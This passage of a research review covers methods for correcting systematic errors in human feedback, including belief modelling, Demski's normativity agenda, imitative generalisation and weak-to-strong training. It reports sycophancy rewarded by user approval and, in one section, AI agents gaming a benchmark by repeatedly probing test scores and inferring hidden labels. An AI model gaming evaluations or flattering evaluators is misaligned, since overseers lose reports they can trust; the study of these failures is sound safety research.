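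The corrected reward requires the true features of the AI's behaviour as well as the features the evaluator believes it has. A simulator records the robot hand's position, and a complete log of an agent's commands can exist even if nobody reads it. But no record shows whether legal advice is sound, so the foundation model would have to judge that itself, and the correction could be no better than its judgement.

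Training then puts optimisation pressure on those features. If the foundation model misclassifies some unusual pose as a firm grasp, a policy rewarded for grasps may learn that pose, just as a policy trained against a sycophancy detector can learn the kind of sycophancy it misses. The guarantees from 2024 and 2025 cover whether the values can be inferred from the judgements, but not what happens when training steers a policy towards outputs on which the features are wrong. Lang and colleagues also assume that evaluators observe the environment itself, which leaves out systems that report on their own actions, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A chatbot's answers are often reports of this kind, so its policy can shape the evaluator's beliefs directly.

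Finally, the method corrects only mistaken beliefs. Suppose an evaluator prefers a long answer because it looks thorough. If "thorough" is among the features, the learner can infer that the evaluator values thoroughness and give no reward to a long answer that lacks it. But an evaluator who simply likes length holds no false belief, so the method will treat length as valuable. The same distinction applies to flattery. Someone who approves of an answer because it repeats their misconception believes the answer is accurate, and the method can correct for that belief. But many of GPT-4o's users could see that it was praising them and liked it, so the method would treat the praise as valuable.

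### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of the foundation-model proposal. Lang and Forré outline research directions for putting belief modelling into practice, but their paper is entirely theoretical. The experimental support is still the four small cases from 2024, in which the simulated evaluators followed the assumed formula and the learner knew their beliefs exactly.

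Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, doubt that the approach will scale. They object that the 2024 theory and a similar method from 2025 require someone to specify evaluators' possible beliefs by hand, and they argue that such a list does not carry over to the open-ended conversations and tasks of language-model agents. The newer proposal would replace the handwritten list with features from a foundation model, so the objection has less force against it, but only if those features cover what evaluators believe.

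In a study with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences between an agent's actions depend on how capable they think the agent is. Changing those beliefs beforehand with a simple intervention produced a statistically significant change in preferences. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer a clip of the car taking the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

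Those evaluators may be right about what happened in the clip, but they disagree about what the agent would do next. A belief model limited to the clip would attribute this disagreement to their values, implying that some people care less about falling off cliffs. A belief model could include expected future behaviour as another feature, but that expectation depends on which other clips the evaluator has seen and what the instructions said, so the same clip can correspond to different beliefs at different times.

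The result also suggests an easier option for developers, which is to correct evaluators' beliefs before collecting their judgements. Dandekar and colleagues suggest bringing evaluators' expectations closer to what the agent can do. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often worse than assuming a realistic one. The white lines in the robot hand's scene were the same type of fix. Lang and colleagues mention two more ways to reduce the need for a belief model. Developers could combine a few labour-intensive judgements based on the full record with many easier ones based on part of it. Evaluators could also question the AI about what it did, but this would help only if there were a way to find out what the system really represents.

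Researchers could test belief modelling before building a foundation-model version by asking evaluators what they think happened as well as which output they prefer. For example, in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could have estimated how likely each program was to handle ordinary and unusual inputs, and the benchmark's tests would have shown whether it did. Researchers could then fit rewards to the stated beliefs, apply them to the test results, and see whether the corrected scores favour programs that work over programs that only appear to. They could also check whether a foundation model, given only what the evaluators saw, gives the same estimates.

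## Learning how feedback should be interpreted

Every correction discussed so far starts with a model of human error, which either a designer writes or the learner infers from tasks with known answers. If that model is wrong, more feedback may not fix it, because the learner misinterprets each new judgement in the same way. Several researchers have asked whether an AI could revise how it interprets feedback as it learns. Their proposals, mostly posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum from around 2020, offer more arguments and sketches than experiments.

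### Extending known mistakes to unfamiliar cases

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the impossibility theorem, describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The robot tried the banned behaviour because it scored well, and similar behaviour probably scores well too. Armstrong would rather the robot treated the rules as examples and worked out what they have in common. Ideally, it would infer from rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people that it shouldn't imprison small children.

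Armstrong also asked whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead. A comment under the post explains when that is likely. A rule against breaking any vase is simpler than a rule about white ones, so a learner that prefers simple rules will generalise as its designers hoped. But if people reward the robot by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is often the simplest theory that fits.

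A related exchange produced a proposal for avoiding this. One participant had warned that a learner will by default count something as legitimate if a human would label it so, which is just a form of approval. The other suggested scoring each situation by how quickly and fully people understand what is going on in it:

1. In very familiar situations, the learner takes people's judgements as accurate.
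2. In moderately familiar ones, people sometimes decide after careful thought that their first judgement was wrong, and the learner studies those cases.
3. In unfamiliar ones, the learner assumes that some judgements are wrong in ways that even careful thought would not reveal, and it extends the pattern from the second group to work out which.

This learner should not end up merely predicting approval, because it starts from the assumption that approval is sometimes mistaken.

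The other participant objected that the learner needs a prior over correct judgements that gives the right answer even where feedback is impossible in principle. For example, suppose people find that 2% of their judgements were wrong in familiar situations and 10% in moderately familiar ones. The error rate in unfamiliar situations will be 18% if it rises by the same amount again, or 50% if it multiplies by the same factor. Both extrapolations fit the data, and the learner couldn't tell from either one which judgements are wrong. The unfamiliar situations also contain mistakes that people could not find by thinking, unlike those in the moderately familiar ones.

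It isn't even clear what "correct" means in the third group. One could define it as what a person would conclude after 500 years of thought, but nobody can run that experiment, and different people might reach different conclusions. The proposal's defender replied that we know something about what failures look like, since they tend to involve extreme cases or answers presented in a seductive way. That is useful, but it is part of the prior that the objection asked for, and it came from people instead of from the feedback.

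### No perfect feedback and no perfect objective

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, turned the problem into a research agenda in *Learning Normativity* (2020). "Normativity" here means how one should behave. In his main example, children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, from corrections that are sometimes wrong, and from grammar rules that have exceptions. Linguists still cannot write down all the rules of English, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people end up writing better than their teachers. Demski wants an AI to learn what people want in the same way, treating each source as evidence rather than as the final standard.

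Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda for the Alignment Forum in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thought the example too neat. Language has no single correct use. Journalism and fiction treat facts differently, and a story can have perfect grammar without being compelling. An AI could beat people at many kinds of writing without coming closer to one ideal. The same doubt is more serious for human values, because there may be no single target against which to judge the feedback wrong.

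Demski's first requirement is that the learner be able to doubt any piece of feedback. Two existing techniques partly meet this requirement. Suppose the learner thinks a picture has a 1% chance of showing a cat, and an evaluator labels it as 90% likely to show one. A Jeffrey update moves the learner to 90% whatever it believed before. With virtual evidence, the label counts only as evidence of a certain strength. If that strength is 9 to 1, the learner moves from 1% to about 8%. Either way, later evidence can overturn the label.

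Both techniques keep the meaning of a label fixed, but Demski wants the learner to be able to reinterpret feedback. It might discover that somebody's judgements are worse just before lunch. It might decide that the distinction between fruit and vegetables is not very useful, and still keep what it learned from labels that relied on that distinction. When an evaluator calls an answer "weird", the learner should consider both that the answer is unusual and that the evaluator thinks it is bad.

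A learner that can reinterpret everything no longer has a fixed loss function, the formula for error that training is meant to minimise. Demski describes a regress in which each attempt to supply one seems to make progress but leaves another formula to write. Designers cannot write down human values, so they have the system learn them. They then have to specify how to learn values, which runs into Armstrong's impossibility theorem. Armstrong proposes giving the learner the right prior information, but if the learner must also get that information from people, someone has to specify how to learn it.

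Demski proposes a single system that learns at all of these levels together. Lessons from one level, such as a preference for simple explanations, would apply at others, so people would not have to give feedback separately at every level. The three reviewers doubted that any version of this would stop the regress. Even if one learner applies a preference for simplicity at every level, something still has to judge how well it does so. If the learner judges itself, what it learns depends heavily on where it starts, and two such learners might never agree. The reviewers did not count this against the agenda, since its purpose was to set out open problems.

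### Why deleting a bad hypothesis teaches so little

The agenda also calls for feedback on how a system reaches its answers, which Demski calls process-level feedback. Two chatbots can give identical good advice, one because the advice is good and the other because the user will like it, so judging the answers cannot distinguish them. Demski argues that manipulation cannot be eliminated without process-level feedback, because the model that best predicts a person's feedback treats that feedback as definitive, and only a direct objection to this way of thinking can count against that model. When a commenter asked for a citation, Demski had none.

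For a Bayesian learner, such an objection amounts to ruling out a hypothesis. Suppose, with invented weights, that a learner has three hypotheses about what makes an answer good. People inspect the first, recognise it as a recipe for flattery, and delete it. Bayes' rule then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one:

| A good answer is one that … | Weight before | After deleting the first |
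|---|---|---|
| the user approves of | 0.20 | 0 |
| a panel of users approves of | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| is accurate and useful | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The second hypothesis has much the same fault as the first, but its weight has gone up. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. When a program is deleted, programs that begin with the same code gain weight along with the rest, though ideally they would lose it. With ordinary evidence, an observation that both of the first two hypotheses predicted badly would lower the weight of both. But the learner has no way to treat a verdict on one hypothesis as evidence about another.

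One could add a second level to the learner that predicts which hypotheses people would reject. Suppose the learner starts out 30% sure that approval-based hypotheses are bad as a group, and that people would reject the first one 90% of the time if the group is bad and 10% of the time if it is not. After the rejection, the learner is 79% sure that the group is bad. If it cuts the second hypothesis's weight by 79%, the weight falls to about 0.06 after rescaling.

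But the second level also consists of hypotheses, and Demski points out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that they are just as likely to be bad. If people cannot give feedback on them, the problem has only moved up a level. The agenda therefore requires every part of the system to be open to feedback, so hypotheses have to evaluate one another and themselves. How much the learner trusts a hypothesis could then depend on how much it already trusts it. New evidence would change how much weight the learner gives each hypothesis, which would change the combined evaluations, which would change the weights again. Demski did not know how such a system should update and suspected that it would have to violate Bayes' rule.

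### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the requirements might be achievable together, Demski sketched a design built from quantilizers. A quantilizer is a mild optimiser. It ranks the options in a fairly safe collection, such as things people commonly do, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best. If a fraction c of the collection is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, the risk of catastrophe is at most c/q. With one catastrophic option in 1,000 and a pick from the top 10%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the ranking puts every catastrophic option first.

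A quantilizer needs a ranking, a safe collection and a value for q, and people could get any of these wrong. In the recursive version, the system learns all three by quantilizing. Each candidate is a package containing an answer to the user's task, a way of ranking other packages, a proposed safe collection of packages and a value for q. The system draws three packages at random, takes the ranking from one, the collection from another and q from the third, and quantilizes with them to get a new package. It repeats this with the new packages until the mixture stops changing. People can give feedback on any part of a package, and the system traces it back to the starting mixtures that tend to produce such packages.

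Demski admitted two failures. First, the designers still fix in advance how a piece of feedback changes the starting mixture, and nothing the system later learns about human error alters that translation. Second, feedback cannot reach some parts of the starting mixture. The mixture could consist mostly of harmful packages that select harmless-looking successors with subtle faults. By the time the mixture settles, the original packages have disappeared, so feedback on the final packages cannot affect them. People could delete harmful packages from the starting mixture by hand, but the system would again learn nothing general from the deletions.

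*Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020) presented a revised design within weeks. All the feedback goes into one pool. The first round takes it literally and selects systems that fit it well. These systems then reinterpret the same pool, using what they have learned about what people mean, to select the next round of systems, and so on. If people have explained that they judge more harshly before lunch, later rounds can discount judgements made then. The first round is literal so that no system can dismiss human feedback altogether.

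That first round looks like a weak point when the errors are systematic. Suppose evaluators choose the longer answer in most comparisons, whatever its quality. A system that recognizes this bias will fit the pool worse than one that shares it, so the literal reading may eliminate the system that could have corrected the others. Picking at random from the top 10% leaves it some chance of surviving. Explicit feedback about the bias would help more, but only if someone has noticed it.

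Demski's other doubts about the revised design were mainly about repeated quantilizing. Each round multiplies the possible risk by 1/q, so in the earlier example the limit on the risk rises from 0.1% to 1% after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three, when it no longer guarantees anything. A badly chosen ranking in one round can also spoil every later one. Comments under the post suggest searching only near the current system and requiring each round to be safer than the last, perhaps by half. If the first round carried a 1% risk and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 2%. But the system itself would estimate those risks, so its first estimate would have to be good. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

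### Reading feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, responded to the agenda with a simpler idea: treat feedback as an attempt to tell the learner something. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) illustrates this with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send one of three messages: that her object is round, that it is red, or "This is not a pipe".

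If Alice says her object is red, the literal meaning leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely. But Bob can reason that she would have called the circle round, so she must have the triangle. The remark about the pipe carries no literal information about the objects, so Bob can take it to mean the blue square, the only object without a better message. If Alice is careless and calls the circle red a fifth of the time, Bob should still be 83% sure of the triangle.

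A communication prior is the assumption that somebody chose a message to convey something. To apply it to feedback, the learner replaces the ideal Alice with a rough model of what a person thinks their feedback will convey. It then looks for the values this person would have tried to express with that feedback. Wentworth suggests that the system could treat even its own source code as a message. If the programmers made an error that didn't wreck everything else, the system might recognise it as unintended.

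The people who compared clips of the robot hand were trying to convey the goal "grasp the ball". A learner that knew they had a goal in mind could look for one that explained their choices, but it would also need a model of their beliefs, because they could not judge depth. Not all feedback is meant to teach, though. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for a flattering reply, for example, may simply be pleased. A learner that treated the thumbs-up as instruction might conclude that the user wanted to encourage flattery.

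Demski objected to building in one particular model of communication, because the system might never get beyond it. He would rather build a system that can learn at every level and then teach it about communication. Wentworth largely agreed, and added that there was essentially no theory of how a system would get beyond its first model. Demski acknowledged that the idea made a start on reinterpretable feedback, which his own design lacked.

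Developers can also change how people give feedback instead of changing the learner's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human participants whether people can be led to express their preferences the way an algorithm assumes. This could reduce the errors that arise when people turn what they want into a choice, but it would do less for people who misjudge what they are looking at.

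### Supervising what the AI concludes from its data

Christiano's proposal, "Learning the Prior", concerns questions that people cannot answer. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version, developed with him at OpenAI, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). An AI trained only on questions that people can answer may answer the others incorrectly, so Barnes and Christiano want people to supervise how it applies what it has learned to them.

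The method searches for a set of notes, z, written in a form that people can understand, which captures what there is to learn from the data. It works roughly as follows:

1. People judge how plausible the notes are, before considering the data.
2. People use the notes to predict the known answers. A model trained to imitate them does most of this work.
3. The search looks for the notes with the highest total score.
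4. People, or the model imitating them, use the winning notes to answer new questions.

The score in the third step is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with people supplying the prior:

score of z = log(plausibility of z) + sum over known answers of log(probability of that answer, given z)

For example, a hospital wants to detect a lung disease from scans, and most of its sick patients happened to be scanned on an older machine. One set of notes links the disease to scans from the older machine, and predictions based on it give the correct diagnosis a probability of 99% on each scan. A second set describes a pale patch low in the lung, and predictions based on it give the correct diagnosis 97%. Over 100 scans, the data favour the first set by about 8 to 1. If doctors considered the second set 1,000 times more plausible beforehand, the combined odds favour it by about 130 to 1, and it will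 still work in a hospital that has only one machine. Training a network on the scans alone would leave out the doctors' judgement, so the network could learn to rely on the machine.

But with 1,000 scans, the data favour the notes about the machine by more than 700 million to 1, and the doctors' prior no longer matters. The notes would then have to get longer, and could describe the patch and add that sicker patients in this hospital went to the older machine. These longer notes would predict the data well, and people would know to ignore the machine at other hospitals.

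The same applies to systematic errors in feedback. If evaluators approved of answers with long lists of citations, whether or not the sources existed, the notes that best predict their approval will mention citations. In an ordinary reward model, that pattern is hidden among billions of weights, but people can read the notes and object to it. The method therefore assumes that people can recognise a bad rule when it is written down, even if they cannot recognise a bad answer. That assumption seems likely to hold for citations, but it probably fails for a bias that the evaluators would defend.

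Training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for suspicious explanations, doesn't force the explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalisation, the answers have to come from the notes, so notes that leave out something important will lead to bad predictions.

Barnes called it a research proposal more than an algorithm. One obstacle is that notes containing everything a capable model has learned would be far too long for anyone to read. With AI assistance, people might judge only whether a change makes the notes more or less plausible. But they cannot score each part separately and add up the results, because two statements that are plausible alone may be absurd together.

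In *Learning Normativity*, Demski guessed that learning a prior from people would get only "99% of the way there", because people do not fully endorse their own reactions. A commenter replied that the method doesn't depend on one person's first reaction. Many people could propose judgements while others decide which to endorse, which would remove mistakes that someone in the group can see.

### Whether a good enough reading would do

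Rohin Shah reviewed Demski's first two posts for the Alignment Newsletter and doubted that an AI needs to learn at every level. He wrote that people often judge badly in the abstract because they overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case, so their feedback on the higher levels might be poor. He thought a fixed way of interpreting feedback could be good enough, especially once a system had a reasonable grasp of how to be helpful. The noisily rational model is crude, and Shah suspected that it succeeds simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

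In their exchange under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski answered that the noisily rational model works for current systems but would eventually lead a much more capable one badly astray. The model has to treat the most common choice as the best one, but in some situations most people choose wrongly, as when evaluators usually prefer a longer answer to a better one. More capability would help a system using this model find what evaluators choose, but would give it no reason to doubt those choices.

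Shah replied that the formula used in training need not limit what the trained system understands. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used the noisily rational model, but the same method could train GPT-3 to interpret instructions by what people mean. Later chatbots partly support this, since RLHF has made them quite good at working out what people mean by clumsy requests. But they apply that understanding to users' requests, while the training process still takes the feedback at face value. GPT-4o may have been able to explain why people enjoy flattery, but training for the April 2025 update still rewarded it for thumbs-ups.

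They also disagreed about levels that people cannot reach. Shah asked what would happen if people could not give useful feedback beyond, say, the fifth level. Demski wanted the system to infer what they would say if they had more working memory. He recognised that the most obvious way to extend their feedback would be to imitate their confusion, so people would have to teach the system not to. Some feedback, such as advice on sound reasoning about probabilities, would help at every level.

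Shah also worried that early feedback might commit the system to a bad interpretation, which it would then apply to everything later. Demski's ideal was to restart training whenever new feedback arrives, so that all the feedback counts from the beginning. This would take far too much compute in practice, and Shah still thought the first interpretation could have a lasting effect. They did not resolve the question.

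The deeper disagreement is about how far a method has to scale. Shah rejected the requirement that a method work at any level of capability. He would accept one that eventually stops working, as long as people can notice, fix it and continue, and the system cannot prevent the fix. For instance, an AI could act only in situations on an approved list, which people expand over time, and otherwise fall back on a safe default. This resembles the familiarity score, except that the system stops in unfamiliar situations instead of guessing which judgements are wrong.

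Demski doubted that developers would know when they had passed the limits of their tools, because a system can be more capable than its performance suggests. He noted that GPT-3 could imitate many different people, which takes more ability than any one imitation shows. He kept working on the agenda, and the sequence *Pointing at Normativity* now includes later posts on meaning, complete feedback, and merging prediction with evidence.

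AI companies' work has so far been closer to Shah's approach. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI rolled back the faulty version, added tests for sycophancy and kept training on human feedback. It could make these fixes because the flattery was obvious within days. If evaluators remain satisfied with a wrong answer, nothing prompts developers to fix it. A learner that reinterprets its feedback would also have no evidence of the mistake, unless that evidence came from outside the evaluators' judgements.

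## Using a pretrained model's knowledge to correct weak labels

A pretrained language model might help identify evaluators' errors because, even before training on feedback, it has been trained on far more text than any evaluator has read. If it can write a complicated program, it probably also has some knowledge of whether the program does what the user asked. Training on feedback would then only need to elicit that knowledge rather than teach the model what good work is, so flawed labels might be enough.

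### A small model in the human's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to test this idea without waiting for AI systems that outperform people. A weak model plays the human evaluator, and a strong model plays the more capable AI. The work was done at OpenAI and first appeared in 2023. The test has three steps:

1. Train the weak model, called the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
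2. Train the strong model, called the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its teacher.

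Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was as capable as GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10%.

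A student can learn the task itself or learn to imitate its teacher, much as Christiano's AI could learn to answer honestly or to predict people. Burns and colleagues found that students did some of both. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the teachers' mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of two-option questions and its student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they are both wrong on at least 10%, and the student has repeated at least a third of the teacher's errors. Students began copying errors before they had seen all the training data once.

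One remedy, a "confidence loss", rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although on a few datasets it helped little or even did some harm. The loss acts as a crude prior because it favors the student's confident answers everywhere, without modeling when the teacher errs. On the reward-model task, training the student first on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, improved performance, but it remained poor.

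### A prior and an error model together

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers at Anthropic had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

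One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It was not the best, but it is the most instructive here because it joins a prior from pretraining to a feedback-error model. (EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden labels and refitting the model that explains them.) It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, using, for example, three differently worded prompts and both orders of the responses. The strength of its preferences gives a prior probability that response A is better.
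2. Describe each pair by four features: the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether student and teacher agree.
3. Fit an error model that uses these features to estimate how likely the teacher is to pick a response when it is better and when it is worse.
4. Combine the prior and the error model by Bayes' rule, then adjust the resulting probabilities to be sharper where the evidence is strong and softer where it is weak.
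5. Train the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
6. Refit the error model with the trained student's predictions, recompute the probabilities, and go round the loop once more.

The table shows, with invented numbers, what the fourth step does when the teacher picks B.

| Student's prior that A is better | Teacher picks B if A is better | Teacher picks B if B is better | Probability that A is better, afterwards |
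|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 52% | 40% | 70% | 38% |

In the first row, the teacher is reliable, so its label overrides the student's preference. In the second and third rows, the teacher is less reliable on pairs of this kind, so the student's preference is kept. In the last row, the student has almost no preference, so even an unreliable teacher's label is kept.

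The method uses no labels known to be correct, so it has to learn the teacher's error rates from the student's prior. If the student is 90% sure of A across many similar pairs and the teacher picks B in half of them, the fitted model will estimate that the teacher picks B at least 44% of the time when A is better. The method therefore assumes that the student's untrained preferences are usually right, and that the student makes mistakes on different pairs from the teacher. The calculation is only loosely Bayesian, because one of the four features, the agreement between student and teacher, already depends on the label that the error model is meant to predict.

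That assumption matters most when both models share a bias. Suppose the longer response is worse in all of 100 pairs, but the student's prior gives it an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher picks it in 90 pairs. These labels exactly fit an error model in which the teacher picks the longer response 95% of the time when it is better and 70% when it is worse, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Bayes' rule then gives the longer response an 84% chance of being better in the 90 pairs where the teacher picked it and 40% in the other ten, so the average is still 80%. Whenever the error model reproduces how often the teacher picks the longer response in a group of similar pairs, the average belief about that group stays at the prior's average. The labels can still change how pairs rank within the group, but they can't correct the student's mistake about the group, and the next round starts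 from a student trained on that mistake.

Some methods have the strong model improve the weak labels by inferring a hidden concept behind them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that the refined labels remain biased if the strong model gives the wrong concepts too much weight.

Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, relies even less on the teacher. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that behaves like a verdict, in that its answer flips when the two responses swap places. The direction does not show which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It also gives more weight in training to examples where the direction and the teacher agree. If the teacher were wrong more often than right, the method would pick the wrong end and reverse the verdict. This is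 the reversed reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and only the assumption that the teacher is right on most examples rules it out here.

### What a score of 0.97 covers

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. In an extreme case, one agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next generation. If the copies' PGRs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 will score about 0.075 higher than a typical one. Agents also worked out some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

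The mathematics and coding tasks were even easier to game. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs against their own tests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so the results on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97 result.

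Transfer to those tasks was mixed. The researchers took the two best methods from the chat task and allowed changes to their settings but not to their design. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. It depended heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much poorer on code, so the usefulness of a prior from pretraining is limited by how well the model knows the subject.

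The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's shorter account describes the method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the EM method.) The researchers' explanation, which matches the last row of the table, is that the model's preferences between the production responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had it answer only A or B, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but nobody has reported a trial that allows reasoning. The PGRs also came from a 4-billion-parameter student, and the researchers warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

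On the chat task, the "correct" answer is whatever the human evaluators chose, because the training labels came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which are collections of human preference judgements. Even a student with a perfect PGR, having removed all the small model's errors, would still reproduce the evaluators' errors. The same is true of the reward-model task in Burns and colleagues' study. These experiments measure how well a student closes the gap between a model's scores and human judgements. Only tasks whose answers don't depend on human judgement, such as mathematics and code, test whether a student can learn the truth despite its teacher's mistakes.

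### Learning when to believe the teacher

EM Posterior estimates the teacher's reliability without any correct labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead learn it from questions with known answers, so they don't have to treat the student's preferences as a guide to the truth. They train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity as it finishes answering, whether the answer is correct. They then use this trust function to score the teacher's answers to new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones.

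For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on one large multiple-choice test and then filtered answers to five others. In six of eight combinations of models, students trained on the trusted answers did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. The results for one student, OLMo2 with 13 billion parameters, show how much the choice of measure matters. Its teacher was right 43.1% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures improvement over the untrained student instead of over the teacher. The PGRs in the table are calculated from their accuracy figures.

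| Training of the student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Random sample of the teacher's answers | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Answers the trust function selected | 80.9% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 1.00 | 100% |

Without any training on the teacher's labels, the student would have a PGR of 0.81 here, because it could already answer most of the questions correctly. A high PGR can therefore reflect good pretraining more than what the student learned from flawed labels. By the stricter measure, training on unfiltered labels hardly improved the student, while training on filtered labels improved it nearly as much as correct labels would have.

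Recovery was 89% to 92% on competition mathematics, where the trust function had learned from easier problems. On chess puzzles it ranged from 76% to 110%, and some students beat those trained on the official answers. This is partly because the filter favours easy puzzles, which suit smaller students early in training. The filter also kept some moves that the dataset marks as wrong but a chess engine rates above the official answer.

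The trust function transferred well between tests in the same format, but less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Its scores seem to depend on the form of the task as well as on whether the answer is right. This is a milder version of a problem with planners trained to reproduce human biases, which also have to assume that mistakes carry over from one task to another.

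A developer with a few correct labels from the new task can check how far to rely on the filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose a cut-off using a standard bound. If a fraction r of n checked answers above the cut-off are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If 4% of 1,000 checked answers are wrong and δ is 5%, the bound is about 8%. With the same error rate on only 200 checked answers, the bound is nearly 13%. In the demonstration, keeping errors below 10% required discarding 84% of the teacher's labels.

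This method is hard to apply to people because nobody can read an evaluator's internal activity the way one reads a model's. The substitutes would be signals such as stated confidence or the time taken to answer, and such signals worked less well even for models. Recovery in the OLMo2 example was only 18% when the filter used the teacher's confidence in its answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

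### Which errors a student inherits

A student that filters out one kind of mistake from a weak teacher may still keep another. Several studies have looked at teachers whose errors follow a pattern.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied cases like cows that usually appear in pastures and camels that usually appear in deserts. A teacher trained on such pictures may rely on the background. What matters in their theory is the share of unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, in the teacher's training data (l), in the data it labels for the student (u) and in the final test (t). When labelled examples for the student are plentiful, and the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to:

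teacher: p + (t − l)²·M

student: 1 + (u − l)²·M

Here p measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and M measures how sharply usual and unusual pictures differ. When p = 3, M = 50, the test is balanced (t = 0.5) and the teacher's training data contain 40% unusual pictures, the teacher's error is 3.5. The student's error is only 1 if its data also contain 40% unusual pictures, but rises to 5.5, worse than the teacher's, if they contain 10%.

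Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory, including one counterintuitive result. When a teacher had learned from heavily skewed data, giving the student more balanced data reduced the gain, because the teacher labels unusual pictures badly and balanced data contain more of its mistakes. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels, improved accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of data and models.

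This is encouraging about one kind of pattern, but the theory assumes that the teacher's training labels were right on average. Both models can represent the correct answer, and the teacher relies on the background only because it had too few examples. Its error shrinks towards zero as it gets more labelled data, whereas collecting more labels from an evaluator who prefers longer answers would not remove that preference.

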